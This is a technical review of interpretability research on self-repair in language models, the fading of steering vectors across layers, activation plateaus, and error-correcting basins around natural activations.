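Of the 81 units, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to this list, because Ahmad and colleagues picked units that promote legible words about truth. Units that react to the core without promoting such words would not be included.

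The same units reacted in the base models, before instruction tuning, so the couplings come from pretraining. Rescaling by the final normalisation explains very little of these reactions.

They fitted the lines at doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested them by measuring every unit at +½ and −½. The predictions' R² ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than using each unit's own average. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range.

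This rules out an abrupt switch for most of these units, but it is weaker evidence for exact proportionality, because the new doses lay between the old ones and almost any smooth response looks fairly straight over a short range. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. The curvature is real but small, and including it typically changed a unit's slope by less than 3%. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test doesn't favor a line over other smooth curves.

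They also tested whether the weights alone could predict which units will react. For each unit, they measured how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions the unit reads, compared with 2,000 random units in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was 0.73, which would be surprising if the slopes were only an artifact of the intervention. But the alignment doesn't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as well with the unit's contribution in the intact model as with the slope.

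### The name-mover circuit again

Ahmad and colleagues had tested only the true/false task and had chosen the units themselves, so they repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small with sentences about Mary and John, for which earlier researchers had already identified the heads. The two names were swapped between the prompts in each pair, and the core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads in the circuit come late enough to react to changes in the core.

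Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, which suppresses tokens that the model is already predicting, had the steepest slope at −0.89, about seven times the next steepest. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. When the researchers also set head 10.7 to each dose, the curve straightened and R² rose from 0.41 to 0.97. Head 11.10 had apparently been responding to the core mainly through head 10.7.

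The result is weakest for the heads that best fit the idea of a backup. Of the four backups that copy the right name, head 9.0 is in the same layer as the core and can't react to it. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had no detectable slope, and head 10.10 had a small slope of −0.018. The third name mover, 10.0, could also react, so the copying backups may have had little to make up for. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers when they looked for backups.

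The statistics for so few heads are also fragile. Without the measurements at dose +1, two of the reachable heads lost significance and one head that comes before the core gained it. With a different way of choosing the unit's replacement value, all ten reachable heads followed the law, but the predictions at the half doses were less accurate.

### A dormant backup can follow a line

A unit counts as a counterweight if it has a negative slope, meaning that its contribution rises as the signal fades. It need not have opposed the signal in the first place. Head 10.0, for example, normally raises the logit of "Mary", as a name mover should, but it counts as a counterweight because it contributes more as the other two name movers fade.

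The same is true of the backup in the OR-gate model. Ablating that backup, B, lowers the margin by 2 × (1 − P), where P is 1 while the primary head runs and 0 once the experimenter ablates it. If the experimenter can also weaken the primary head gradually, B's contribution is 0 when P is 1, 1 when P is ½, and 2 when P is 0. These points lie on a line with a negative slope, even though B is completely dormant in the intact model. If B switched on only when P fell below some threshold, the plot of its contribution against P would bend.

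The shape of a unit's response shows whether it reacts gradually or has a threshold, but we need its contribution at dose +1 to tell whether it normally opposes the signal, supports it or does nothing. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found show that backups react gradually, but they don't show that backups are really opponents.

Their data contain a unit that fits both descriptions. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. In the intact model it contributes 0.095 − 0.093 = 0.002, so ablating it would show almost no effect. With the core inverted, it contributes 0.095 + 0.093 = 0.188. Gong and colleagues could fairly call this neuron dormant because its net contribution is close to zero, and Ahmad and colleagues could fairly say that it is coupled to the core all along, because two contributions of about 0.09 cancel in the intact model.

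Recruited repair and standing opposition can therefore both occur in one model, in different units and sometimes in the same unit. Qwen's neuron 13033 is a clear case of standing opposition. Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule out a unit that has no coupling in the intact model and activates only under ablation.

One of their results suggests that some units respond only once most of the signal is gone. In Mistral, which has two core neurons, inverting both raised the contributions of opposing units by more than the sum of the increases from inverting each alone. If the responses were purely proportional, the separate increases would add up exactly to the joint one. Gemma did not show this effect at the same dose, where the average increase was 0.43 with both neurons inverted together and 0.34 and 0.13 with the two inverted separately.

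### From a weaker signal to a stronger one

If a counterweight opposes a signal in proportion to its strength, it should also oppose a signal that an experimenter adds. Ahmad and colleagues' experiment covered only one direction of steering. On a true statement, pushing the core toward "false" lowers the dose from +1 through 0 and past −1, which is the range they measured. Pushing it further toward "true" raises the dose above +1, which they did not test.

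In the measured range, counterweights do counteract the change. When the researchers inverted Gemma's core, one neuron's contribution equaled 17% of the margin lost on true statements and 25% on false ones. The effect differs greatly between models. In Llama, the corresponding neuron supplied less than 2% of the remaining margin on true statements, and in Qwen, neuron 13033 still counted against the correct verdict at that dose.

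Effects at doses above +1 can only be extrapolated. If the linear trend for Qwen's neuron 13033 continued, its contribution would go from −2.94 at dose +1 to −4.10 at dose +2. But the neuron departed from that trend shortly beyond −1, so there is little reason to trust the trend beyond +1. Relays would also strengthen an added signal, and nobody has added up the reactions of every unit in a model. These slopes describe reactions to one or two neurons, whereas a steering vector can affect many later units directly.

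Rushing and Nanda tested added signals directly by adding an attention head's output back into the stream that the head reads. In GPT-2 Medium, adding 1, 3 and 5 times the output of head 21.1 lowered the head's direct effect in proportion to the amount added. They called such heads self-repressing. They also found self-reinforcing heads, whose direct effects grew, and heads that showed both behaviors, so opposition to an added signal isn't a general rule.

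### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda favor the iterative inference hypothesis as an explanation for why models repair themselves. On this view the residual stream holds a running guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the guess's error. *Is One Layer Enough?* traces the idea to work on residual networks in 2017 and 2018, before researchers had found self-repair in language models.

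For the sentences about Mary and John, the hypothesis is that an earlier component writes a signal that a name needs copying. Many later heads can copy the name. The first to read the signal does so and writes that the task is complete, so the others do nothing. If an experimenter removes the first head, the original signal is still in the stream, and a later head acts on it without any component having to detect that another is missing.

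A simple version of the hypothesis also predicts a line. Suppose the right amount of support for "Mary" is T, the stream already contains s, and a later unit supplies a fraction g of the difference:

contribution = g × (T − s)

With T = 3 and g = 0.5, the unit contributes nothing when s is 3, 0.5 when s is 2, and 1 when s is 1, so it acts as a gradual backup with a slope of −0.5. This doesn't explain why a unit like Qwen's neuron 13033 should lower the margin on statements the model judges correctly, since there is no error to reduce. Calibration, which favors less confident predictions, explains that better.

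Rushing and Nanda have some evidence for the hypothesis. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even in the intact model. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying the name. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that something written to the stream between them normally stops the backups from copying. The self-repressing heads also fit the hypothesis, since a head that reads its own output may be picking up a signal that its task is done.

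Other studies support the broader idea of gradual refinement. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that suit the context. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) ran some layers of trained models several times on the same stream and found modest but consistent gains in accuracy. Neither result shows that a layer measures an error and corrects it, which is the part of the hypothesis that would explain self-repair.

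*Is One Layer Enough?* cites self-repair as support for iterative inference. This is a reasonable way to check a prediction, but self-repair isn't independent evidence for iterative inference when that hypothesis is used to explain it.

Some evidence also goes against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that other components don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or of heads that attend to the previous token. Some tasks also need several heads in a fixed order, which doesn't fit a process where any later layer can do the work. They conclude that many heads may not work iteratively.

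*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives mixed support to the idea that layers correct a prediction in small steps. In the second half of the models it studied, layers did not build further on the intermediate results of earlier ones, which fits a series of small adjustments. But the depth of processing did not increase with the complexity of the input. If layers kept correcting the prediction until the error was small, harder inputs should need more of them.

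Patrawala and colleagues give a different reason for opposition between layers. Under their propose-and-reject hypothesis, each layer removes wrong candidates. This fits their finding that most reversals come in the very next layer. If layers were only clearing out information the model no longer needed, any later layer could do it, and waiting would let more layers use the information first.

Self-repair may also have no single purpose. Training doesn't optimise a model's behaviour in the artificial states that ablation creates, so some compensation may just be how ordinary components respond to unusual input, as Rushing and Nanda found for the final normalisation.

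## How an added vector fades across layers

Later layers can also react to a steering vector that an experimenter adds. To measure this, researchers run the model on the same text with and without the vector and subtract one residual stream from the other at every layer.

Suppose the experimenter adds αv just after layer k, where v has length 1 and α is the strength. Whatever the model wrote before that point is the same in both runs and drops out of the subtraction. At a later layer l, the difference is

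D(l) = αv + Δa(k+1) + Δm(k+1) + … + Δa(l) + Δm(l)

Each Δa or Δm is the change that the vector causes in the output of one attention part or one MLP. The projection of the difference on v is then

D(l) · v = α + [Δa(k+1) + Δm(k+1) + … + Δa(l) + Δm(l)] · v

Attenuation means that this projection shrinks from layer to layer. The stream doesn't decay on its own, so the projection can fall below α only if later outputs change in the direction opposite to v. An MLP can cause this by writing less along v than it would have, even if the amount is still positive. Writing 1 unit instead of 3 reduces the projection by 2, as does writing −2 instead of 0.

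### The residual-recovery experiment

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, can report changes to its own activations. As part of that study, they tracked added vectors through the model's layers. They made a vector for a concept such as "origami" by subtracting the model's average activation on unrelated words from its average activation on that word. They then scaled the vector to length 1, multiplied it by a coefficient and added it to the activations at the tokens of one sentence in the prompt.

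At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the steered and unsteered streams, the ratio of their lengths, and the projection of their difference onto the injected direction. The cosine similarity returned toward 1, and the projection fell along a curve they describe as exponential, though they don't state a rate. They conclude that the network actively attenuates perturbations.

The cosine between the original and changed streams would return toward 1 even if no later layer reacted to the added vector, so its return isn't evidence of self-repair. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 50 gives a cosine of 50/√(50² + 10²), or 0.981. Layers keep adding to the stream, so it should grow longer with depth, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* points out. Once the stream has grown to length 200, the cosine is 0.999, even though the whole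 vector is still there.

In this example, the projection stays at 10 throughout. The falling projection in Llama is therefore better evidence, because it shows that the outputs of later layers shifted in the opposite direction to the vector. But the vector's effect could have either disappeared or moved into other directions.

### Dilution, translation and cancellation

An added vector can seem to fade for several reasons. Dilution happens when the rest of the residual stream grows, so the vector makes up a smaller share of each layer's normalised input. Translation happens when later components respond to the vector by writing in other directions, so its effect continues in another form. Cancellation happens when later components write in the direction opposite to the vector, without carrying its effect forward in another form.

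The table starts from the same stream of length 50 and vector of length 10. Any new direction is at right angles to both.

| What later layers do | Projection on v | Length of the difference | Cosine of the difference with v | Cosine of the two streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.981 |
| Dilution: the stream grows to 200 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Cancellation: −8 along v | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.999 |
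| Translation: −8 along v, +8 elsewhere | 2 | 8.2 | 0.24 | 0.987 |
| Translation: v stays, +8 elsewhere | 10 | 12.8 | 0.78 | 0.969 |

The projection is 2 both when later layers cancel most of the added vector and when they move most of it into other directions. The length of the whole difference between the two streams distinguishes these cases. The cosine between the streams also distinguishes them in the table, but it would be above 0.999 in both cases if the stream's length also grew to 200. The ratio of the two streams' lengths is a poor substitute because it barely changes in either case.

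Hahami and colleagues don't report two controls that would help explain the fading. The first adds a random vector of the same length at the same layer. If it shrinks just as fast, the shrinking isn't a specific response to the concept vector. The second freezes later components at their unsteered outputs. With all of them frozen, the difference between the steered and unsteered streams stays at exactly αv, and the cosine between the streams reflects only dilution. Letting one component react at a time would then show which ones write against the vector.

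### What gated MLPs subtract

Cancellation does occur in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it seems to be mostly indiscriminate. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, traced it to the MLPs of this and nine other models. These MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron reads the normalised stream z in two ways and multiplies the results:

output = φ(g · z) × (u · z) × d

Here g holds the gate weights, u the input weights and d the output weights, and φ is an activation function, either SiLU or GELU. A gate is closed when g · z is zero or less. A closed gate can still pass a small signal with its sign flipped, because SiLU and GELU are slightly negative for negative inputs. With SiLU, a gate input of −1 gives −0.27, so if the neuron reads 2 units along u, it writes −0.54 units along d. When d points the same way as u, this subtracts part of what the neuron read.

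In the middle layers, 53 to 91% of neurons have output weights that point along their input weights, and 62 to 83% of gates are closed at a given token. When such a neuron's gate is closed, it subtracts a little of the direction it reads. Together, these subtractions make the next MLP cancel 15 to 46% of an added vector, on average across directions. The effect varies widely between directions, and MLPs amplify a fifth to a third of them.

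To test the cause, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of the activation function. The MLPs' average contraction ended at 2%, compared with 29% in a copy given the same training but with its activation function unchanged. The altered model also predicted text somewhat worse.

Patrawala and colleagues took the two clusters of eigenvalues as a sign that a layer selects which parts of the previous layer's output to reverse. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also found two clusters when they replaced that output with the same layer's output at a different token, and the next layer damped this unrelated output slightly more than the original. Opposition between neighboring layers is therefore weak evidence that a layer rejects wrong candidates.

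An added vector may fade simply because each layer shrinks it by a similar proportion. In the Llama 3.1 8B cases that Patrawala and colleagues analysed, a whole layer shrank a random direction by about 31%. If every layer removed 30% of an added vector, the projection would fall exponentially, with 17% left after five layers, even if no component detected the injection.

That calculation extrapolates a long way, though. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the MLPs' average contraction using changes 2% as long as the stream, and they didn't test steering vectors. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found that the stream in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct typically has a length of about 2.5 after layer 2. Hahami and colleagues used a coefficient of 5 there, which adds a vector twice as long as the stream.

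### Where the effect goes

The clearest evidence of translation comes from vectors that researchers trained rather than extracted from activations. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained one vector separately for each layer of two models, then tracked the difference each vector caused.

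In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an added vector changed the next layer's activations in nearly the same direction at every token, with a cosine of at least 0.8 between each token's change and the average change. The cosine fell in deeper layers but stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the final layers, so the vectors' effects didn't become random noise.

When the difference made by an early vector reached a much later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer. Yet after the final layer, the average differences made by all but the last layer's vector had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. Later layers had turned nearly perpendicular changes into much the same change. Neither dilution nor the simple cancellation in the table can do this, because neither gives the difference a new direction. Sinii and colleagues did not report the difference's projection on the original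 vector, so it's unclear how much of that vector remained.

Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, compared the difference directly with the added vector. In the 24-layer Qwen3.5-0.8B, the cosine between them was 0.62 at layer 12, where Zhao added the vector, 0.42 at layer 17 and 0.18 at layer 23. The table shows that this cosine can fall even if the whole vector stays in the stream. The 0.62 at layer 12 is also odd, because the difference immediately after the addition is the vector itself, so the cosine should be 1. Perhaps the two runs had generated different text.

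The projection on an added vector can fall even when the model keeps the concept, because later layers may translate the concept into a new direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked the directions for 17 concepts in 29 models and found that they rotate substantially over the layers in which a concept forms. A vector extracted at layer 10 may therefore not match the same concept's direction at layer 20.

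However, the model's answer can keep depending on the original vector many layers after it is added. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They added a vector at an early layer and subtracted it at a later one. Its effect on the answer should have survived if the layers in between had already converted it into something that no longer needed the original vector. In all fourteen cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and 18 to 25 in Llama-3.1-8B.

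This test doesn't show how much of the vector was left. If attenuation has reduced the projection from 10 to 2, subtracting the full 10 leaves −8, and that push in the opposite direction could remove the effect by itself. Subtracting only the remaining 2 would be a cleaner test. The vectors were also 77 times as long as the natural change in activation in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, in the settings that Shih and colleagues examined most closely.

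A shrinking projection doesn't imply that the two runs are converging, either. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that extremely small changes grew through the layers at similar rates, whichever direction they started in. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that, in two small models, training increased how much every layer stretches the direction it stretches most. Neither result concerns steering vectors, but both show that differences between runs can grow.

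### Why late injections fail

In one task, Hahami and colleagues gave the model ten sentences, added a concept vector to one of them, and asked which it was. When they added the vector at layer 2 with a coefficient of 5, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4 (with a coefficient of 8), but no better than guessing from layer 11 onward. The researchers used attenuation to explain this pattern.

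In another task, they added vectors of different strengths to two sentences and asked the model which sentence had the stronger one. Accuracy reached 83% when the vectors were added at layer 3 but averaged 47% for layers 15 to 30, about the 50% expected from guessing. These tasks are more informative than asking whether the model detects an added vector, because adding one also raises its preference for "yes" on unrelated questions. Adding a vector at layer 0 raised that preference by 3.19 logits on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

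Hahami and colleagues say that late injections fail partly because few layers remain to compute an answer and partly because attenuation weakens the vector before it can affect the output. The attenuation explanation is hard to accept because a vector added at layer 2 passes through 29 more layers, while one added at layer 20 passes through only 11. If each layer removed 10% of the vector, about 5% of the early one would reach the end, compared with 31% of the late one. If attenuation were the only factor, early injections should do worse, unless late layers remove a much larger share than early ones. Hahami and colleagues don't compare rates for different injection layers, and the reversals between neighboring layers are strongest in the first two-thirds of a model.

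An early injection can succeed despite attenuation if attention copies the information elsewhere before the vector fades. In a five-sentence version with the vector added at layer 2, the final token's attention increased most toward the altered sentence in all 32 heads of layer 3, on every trial. The accuracy of answers decoded from the residual stream at the final token then rose slowly, from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. A vector added at layer 20 misses most of this process, so it could fail even if it never faded.

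Steering at a late layer can also fail when the added vector fades little or not at all. In a supplementary test, Shih and colleagues added their function vectors after the final layer, where no later layer could counteract them. The effect was close to zero, although the same vectors worked well when added early. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that vectors trained for layers near the output helped less than those trained for earlier layers, even though they shifted the next layer's activations by a larger relative amount. A late vector can work if it acts directly on the output. The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B recovered over half of the gain from full training, mainly by making "To" a more likely first token.

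Where the vector is added may also matter. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that, in models that process images, steering at the image tokens had less effect in deeper layers. Zeroing the stream at all image tokens after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the output, so later layers were hardly using those positions. Hahami and colleagues likewise added vectors to earlier sentences and read the answer at the final token.

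Another possible cause is that they used the same coefficients at every layer, which makes an added vector relatively smaller from the start wherever the activations are longer. The largest coefficient in the ten-sentence task was 20. At layer 20, this would match the relative size of a coefficient of 5 at layer 2 only if the layer 20 stream had a length of about 10 or less. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a fixed range of coefficients stopped working at 92% of the depth of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and attributes the failure to the longer activations there.

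Later injections don't fail in every model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 was best at recognizing a concept when it was injected about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injections at layers 21 to 42 began to affect the model's "yes" answer only around layer 48. The effect peaked near layer 60 and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. That drop is in the effect on the answer, so it doesn't show that the vector itself faded.

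Rubin and colleagues made injections at different depths more comparable by scaling each vector to the length of the stream. They used a nine-sentence version of the task and OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers. With a vector four times as long as the typical stream, the model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time when they added it at layer 0, but only 37.7% of the time at layer 6. Eighteen layers after the layer-6 injection, a simple classifier reading the stream at the answer position still identified the sentence 83.1% of the time. The information had reached the answer position, and 57 layers remained after the injection, so neither attenuation nor a shortage of layers explains the drop well. Rubin and colleagues caution that a classifier can pick up features that the model doesn't use.

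## Activation plateaus and basins

Steering experiments usually add a vector at a few fixed strengths, while other experiments change an activation in many small steps and record how later layers respond to each step. Often the output hardly changes at first and then changes abruptly. Researchers call the initial flat stretch an activation plateau.

### How to measure a plateau

The experiment starts with two prompts that differ only in their last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The experimenter runs both and saves the residual stream at the last token after an early layer. The remaining steps are:

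1. Mix the two saved activations, moving from the first to the second in small steps.
2. Patch each mixture into the model at the last token and let the later layers recompute.
3. Record the result, x, which can be the logits or the stream at a later layer.
4. Compare x with A and B, the results for the two unaltered prompts.

The comparison uses the relative distance

d = |x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|)

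The value d is 0 when the result matches the first prompt's and 1 when it matches the second's. If the later layers were linear, a mixture containing 30% of the second activation would move the result 30% of the way from A to B, so d would be 0.3 and the plot would be a straight diagonal. With a plateau, the curve stays near 0, climbs steeply at a boundary and then stays near 1.

Mixing two activation vectors along a straight line can shorten the result. For example, the midpoint between two vectors of length 10 at right angles has a length of only 7.07. A small change has a larger effect after normalisation when the residual stream vector is short, so many experimenters rotate from one direction to the other and adjust the length separately.

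A curve can be flat even if later layers don't remove the change. Suppose the two prompts' saved activations differ by 10 units, and later layers write outputs that differ by another 200 units, at right angles to the first 10. If those layers switch from one output to the other halfway along the path, then for a 20% mixture, x is 2 units from A and about 200 from B, so d is 0.01 instead of 0.2, although the stream still contains the full 2 units of change. A plateau therefore means that a change has little effect compared with switching prompts completely. Attenuation is a stronger claim, because it requires the added vector itself to shrink.

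### From GPT-2 Small to larger models

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reported plateaus in GPT-2 Small. They took the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of ten-token pieces of web text, and rotated it toward random directions without changing its length. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This is a large rotation, because the part of the rotated vector perpendicular to its original direction is 64% as long as the whole vector.

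The flatness depends on the starting point. When Heimersheim and Mendel began from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities changed from the first step. They caution that this could have a trivial explanation, which is that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations that no text produces.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) attribute plateaus to training. They tested five models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. OLMo models with random weights gave nearly straight curves. The curves steepened as training went on and were steeper in larger models. The steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion one.

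An average curve can steepen because more pairs of prompts become separated by a boundary or because each boundary becomes narrower. To see which, Janiak and colleagues took a flat slice through three activations in OLMo-7B and colored each point by which of the three it resembled in its effect on the output. Early in training, the colors blended smoothly. Later, they formed solid patches with narrow borders, which shows that boundaries narrowed, at least in this slice.

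Janiak and colleagues call these patches stable regions and suggest that each holds prompts with similar meanings. In Qwen2-0.5B, switching the last word of the sentence about the house from "very" to "in" gave two plateaus and a jump. Switching "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line, and two more pairs of each kind behaved the same way. But the straight lines are weak evidence that similar prompts share a region, because every curve was scaled to end at 1, which hides how far the output moved in total. Two prompts in the same region should have nearly the same output, and checking this requires the unscaled distance. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

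Stable regions seem to be much larger than polytopes, the cells of activation space within which no neuron switches on or off. A path between two dissimilar prompts appears to cross one stable-region boundary, while many neurons presumably switch along the way. However, in GPT-2 Large, neurons change sign more often per unit of distance near a stable-region boundary than elsewhere.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and in five models from other families. They rotated activations toward chosen directions, whereas Janiak and colleagues moved between prompts, which may explain the different results for Gemma.

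### Which components produce the plateau

Plateaus form gradually. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, each layer after the patched one flattens the ends of the curve a little more and steepens the middle. The sharpness of the curve depends most on the number of layers between the patch and the measurement, although early layers sharpen it more than late ones do.

To test whether the plateau depends on a component, researchers freeze the component's output at its average over all the mixtures. In GPT-2 Large, freezing the attention outputs hardly changes the curve, while freezing the MLP outputs removes the plateaus completely. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the effect mainly to MLPs.

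Attention heads contribute little to the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, although they can produce plateaus in principle. The softmax in a head turns scores into weights between 0 and 1, so once one token's score is far above the others, raising it further changes almost nothing. Moving the residual stream in a direction that affects one score would then produce a flat stretch, a jump and another flat stretch in the head's output.

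The MLPs' sensitivity explains the shape of the curve. Their Jacobians, which describe the response to small changes, have much larger entries at the boundary than on either side. Each MLP therefore spreads out mixtures near the boundary, and after a few layers most mixtures are close to one end or the other.

Normalisation could also explain the plateaus, because the stream's length dips near the boundary. But plateaus are almost unchanged in a GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, one of the models that Baroni and colleagues released. The comparison is fairly clean, since removing LayerNorm makes these models only slightly less accurate. In GPT-2 XL, for example, it raised the prediction loss by 0.03. However, these models had LayerNorm until fine-tuning removed it. Plateaus could depend on LayerNorm to form but persist after its removal, or the MLPs could have taken over LayerNorm's role.

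### Error correction in superposition

One theoretical explanation for plateaus involves interference between features. A stream with d entries has room for only d directions at right angles, but a network can represent more than d features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference. If three active features each overlap by 0.1 with a fourth that is absent, a later layer that reads the fourth gets 0.3 instead of 0.

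The error can grow, because the next layer computes with the wrong value and adds more interference. If each layer multiplied an error of 0.1 by 1.5, the error would pass 0.5 after four layers, and the network could no longer distinguish a present feature from an absent one.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a network can prevent this by placing error-correction layers between the layers that compute. Their correction relies on a function that rounds values toward 0 or 1:

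round(x) = 3 × [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Everything below 1/3 becomes 0, everything above 2/3 becomes 1, and only values in between keep varying. Applying the function twice narrows the range that still varies:

| Value of the feature | After one rounding | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
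| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The result is shaped like a plateau plot, flat at both ends with a steep middle that covers a third of the range after one rounding and a ninth after two. Plateaus in GPT-2 Large sharpen with depth in the same way.

A real correction layer can't round each feature separately, because it has fewer neurons than features. In the proof, each active feature writes +1 or −1 to its own small random set of neurons. The layer rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, and later layers recover a feature by averaging over its set. This works if interference shifts each neuron by less than 1/3 and few active features share a neuron. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width d can then emulate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer, at any depth within polynomial limits.

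Heimersheim and Mendel used this theory to predict plateaus before looking for them. They suppose that a real activation contains roughly 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A small random push changes thousands of features slightly, so each stays below its threshold and the next correction removes the change. A larger push takes some features past their thresholds, and the output jumps. A random starting vector presumably has many features at in-between values, where even a small push affects the output. This is consistent with its lack of a plateau.

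Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for error correction. Their proof shows that a network could compute this way, but doesn't show that training leads to it. The proof also assumes features that are either present or absent, with few present at once, in a network without attention or a residual stream. The theory also makes the more demanding prediction that a network should respond more readily to a push along a single feature's direction.

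### Other reasons for a flat response

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could instead reflect learned robustness. Many contexts are followed by the same word. A model does well if it responds weakly to differences among contexts that share a next word and strongly to differences between contexts that don't, whether or not its features overlap.

Something similar happens in networks that classify inputs. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found that training stretches the space along the boundaries between classes, so that a small step there changes the network's internal representation more than the same step elsewhere. Very wide networks with random weights stretched no region more than another. Choosing the next token is also a form of classification, and the nearly straight curves in untrained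 OLMo models are as consistent with this account as with error correction.

A third explanation is that natural activations lie on a thin, curved surface within activation space, and that later layers move a point back when something pushes it off. If the surface were a circle of radius 10, a layer that moved points back to the circle would undo a move out to radius 12 but keep a move around the circle. This might explain the straight curve between "mist" and "dust", if the path between two similar prompts stays close to the surface.

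The three accounts are hard to separate because they overlap. Rounding each feature to its nearest valid value is also a way of returning to natural activations. Sharpening with depth doesn't distinguish between them, since any process that contracts the ends and stretches the middle would sharpen when repeated. A better test would compare two equally large changes, one that stays on the surface of natural activations and one that leaves it. Learned robustness predicts a difference only if one of the changes affects the likely next word.

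Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, observe that prompts with related meanings often have similar activations at certain layers. To explain this, they propose that layers act as contractions, which bring points closer together, and draw activations toward an attractor for each concept. Their methods for acting on these attractors match or beat specialised ones at tasks such as translation and reducing hallucinations. But a single contraction of the whole space would draw every activation to the same point, so if each concept has its own attractor, something must also keep the concepts apart.

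### Basins around natural activations

Finlayson and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for both the contraction and the separation in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved an activation x around a circle centered on zero:

γ(θ) = |x| × (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is the direction of x, u is a direction perpendicular to it, and θ is the angle. Every point on the circle has the same length as x. Finlayson and colleagues passed the circle through one or more layers and measured norm growth and speed at each angle. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Speed is how fast the output moves as the angle changes. They call a region where speed is low a basin. Points in a basin end up closer together than points elsewhere on the circle.

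They compared natural activations with three kinds of synthetic ones. The simplest were vectors with random directions and realistic lengths. "Shuffled" activations took each entry from a different natural activation. "Gaussian" activations were random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, which made them the hardest of the three to tell apart from natural ones.

Natural activations usually grew modestly in a layer, while points further around the circle grew much more. At several layers, the natural activation also sat on a small peak within this low-growth region. Shuffled and Gaussian activations fell in the low-growth region but not on the peak, and at many layers they shrank. A layer can shrink the residual stream only by adding a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions.

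Norm growth alone could therefore distinguish natural from Gaussian activations. At each model's best layer, the ROC-AUC was 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. At some other layers it was much lower, for example 0.621 at layer 4 in Qwen and 0.555 at layer 31 in Llama.

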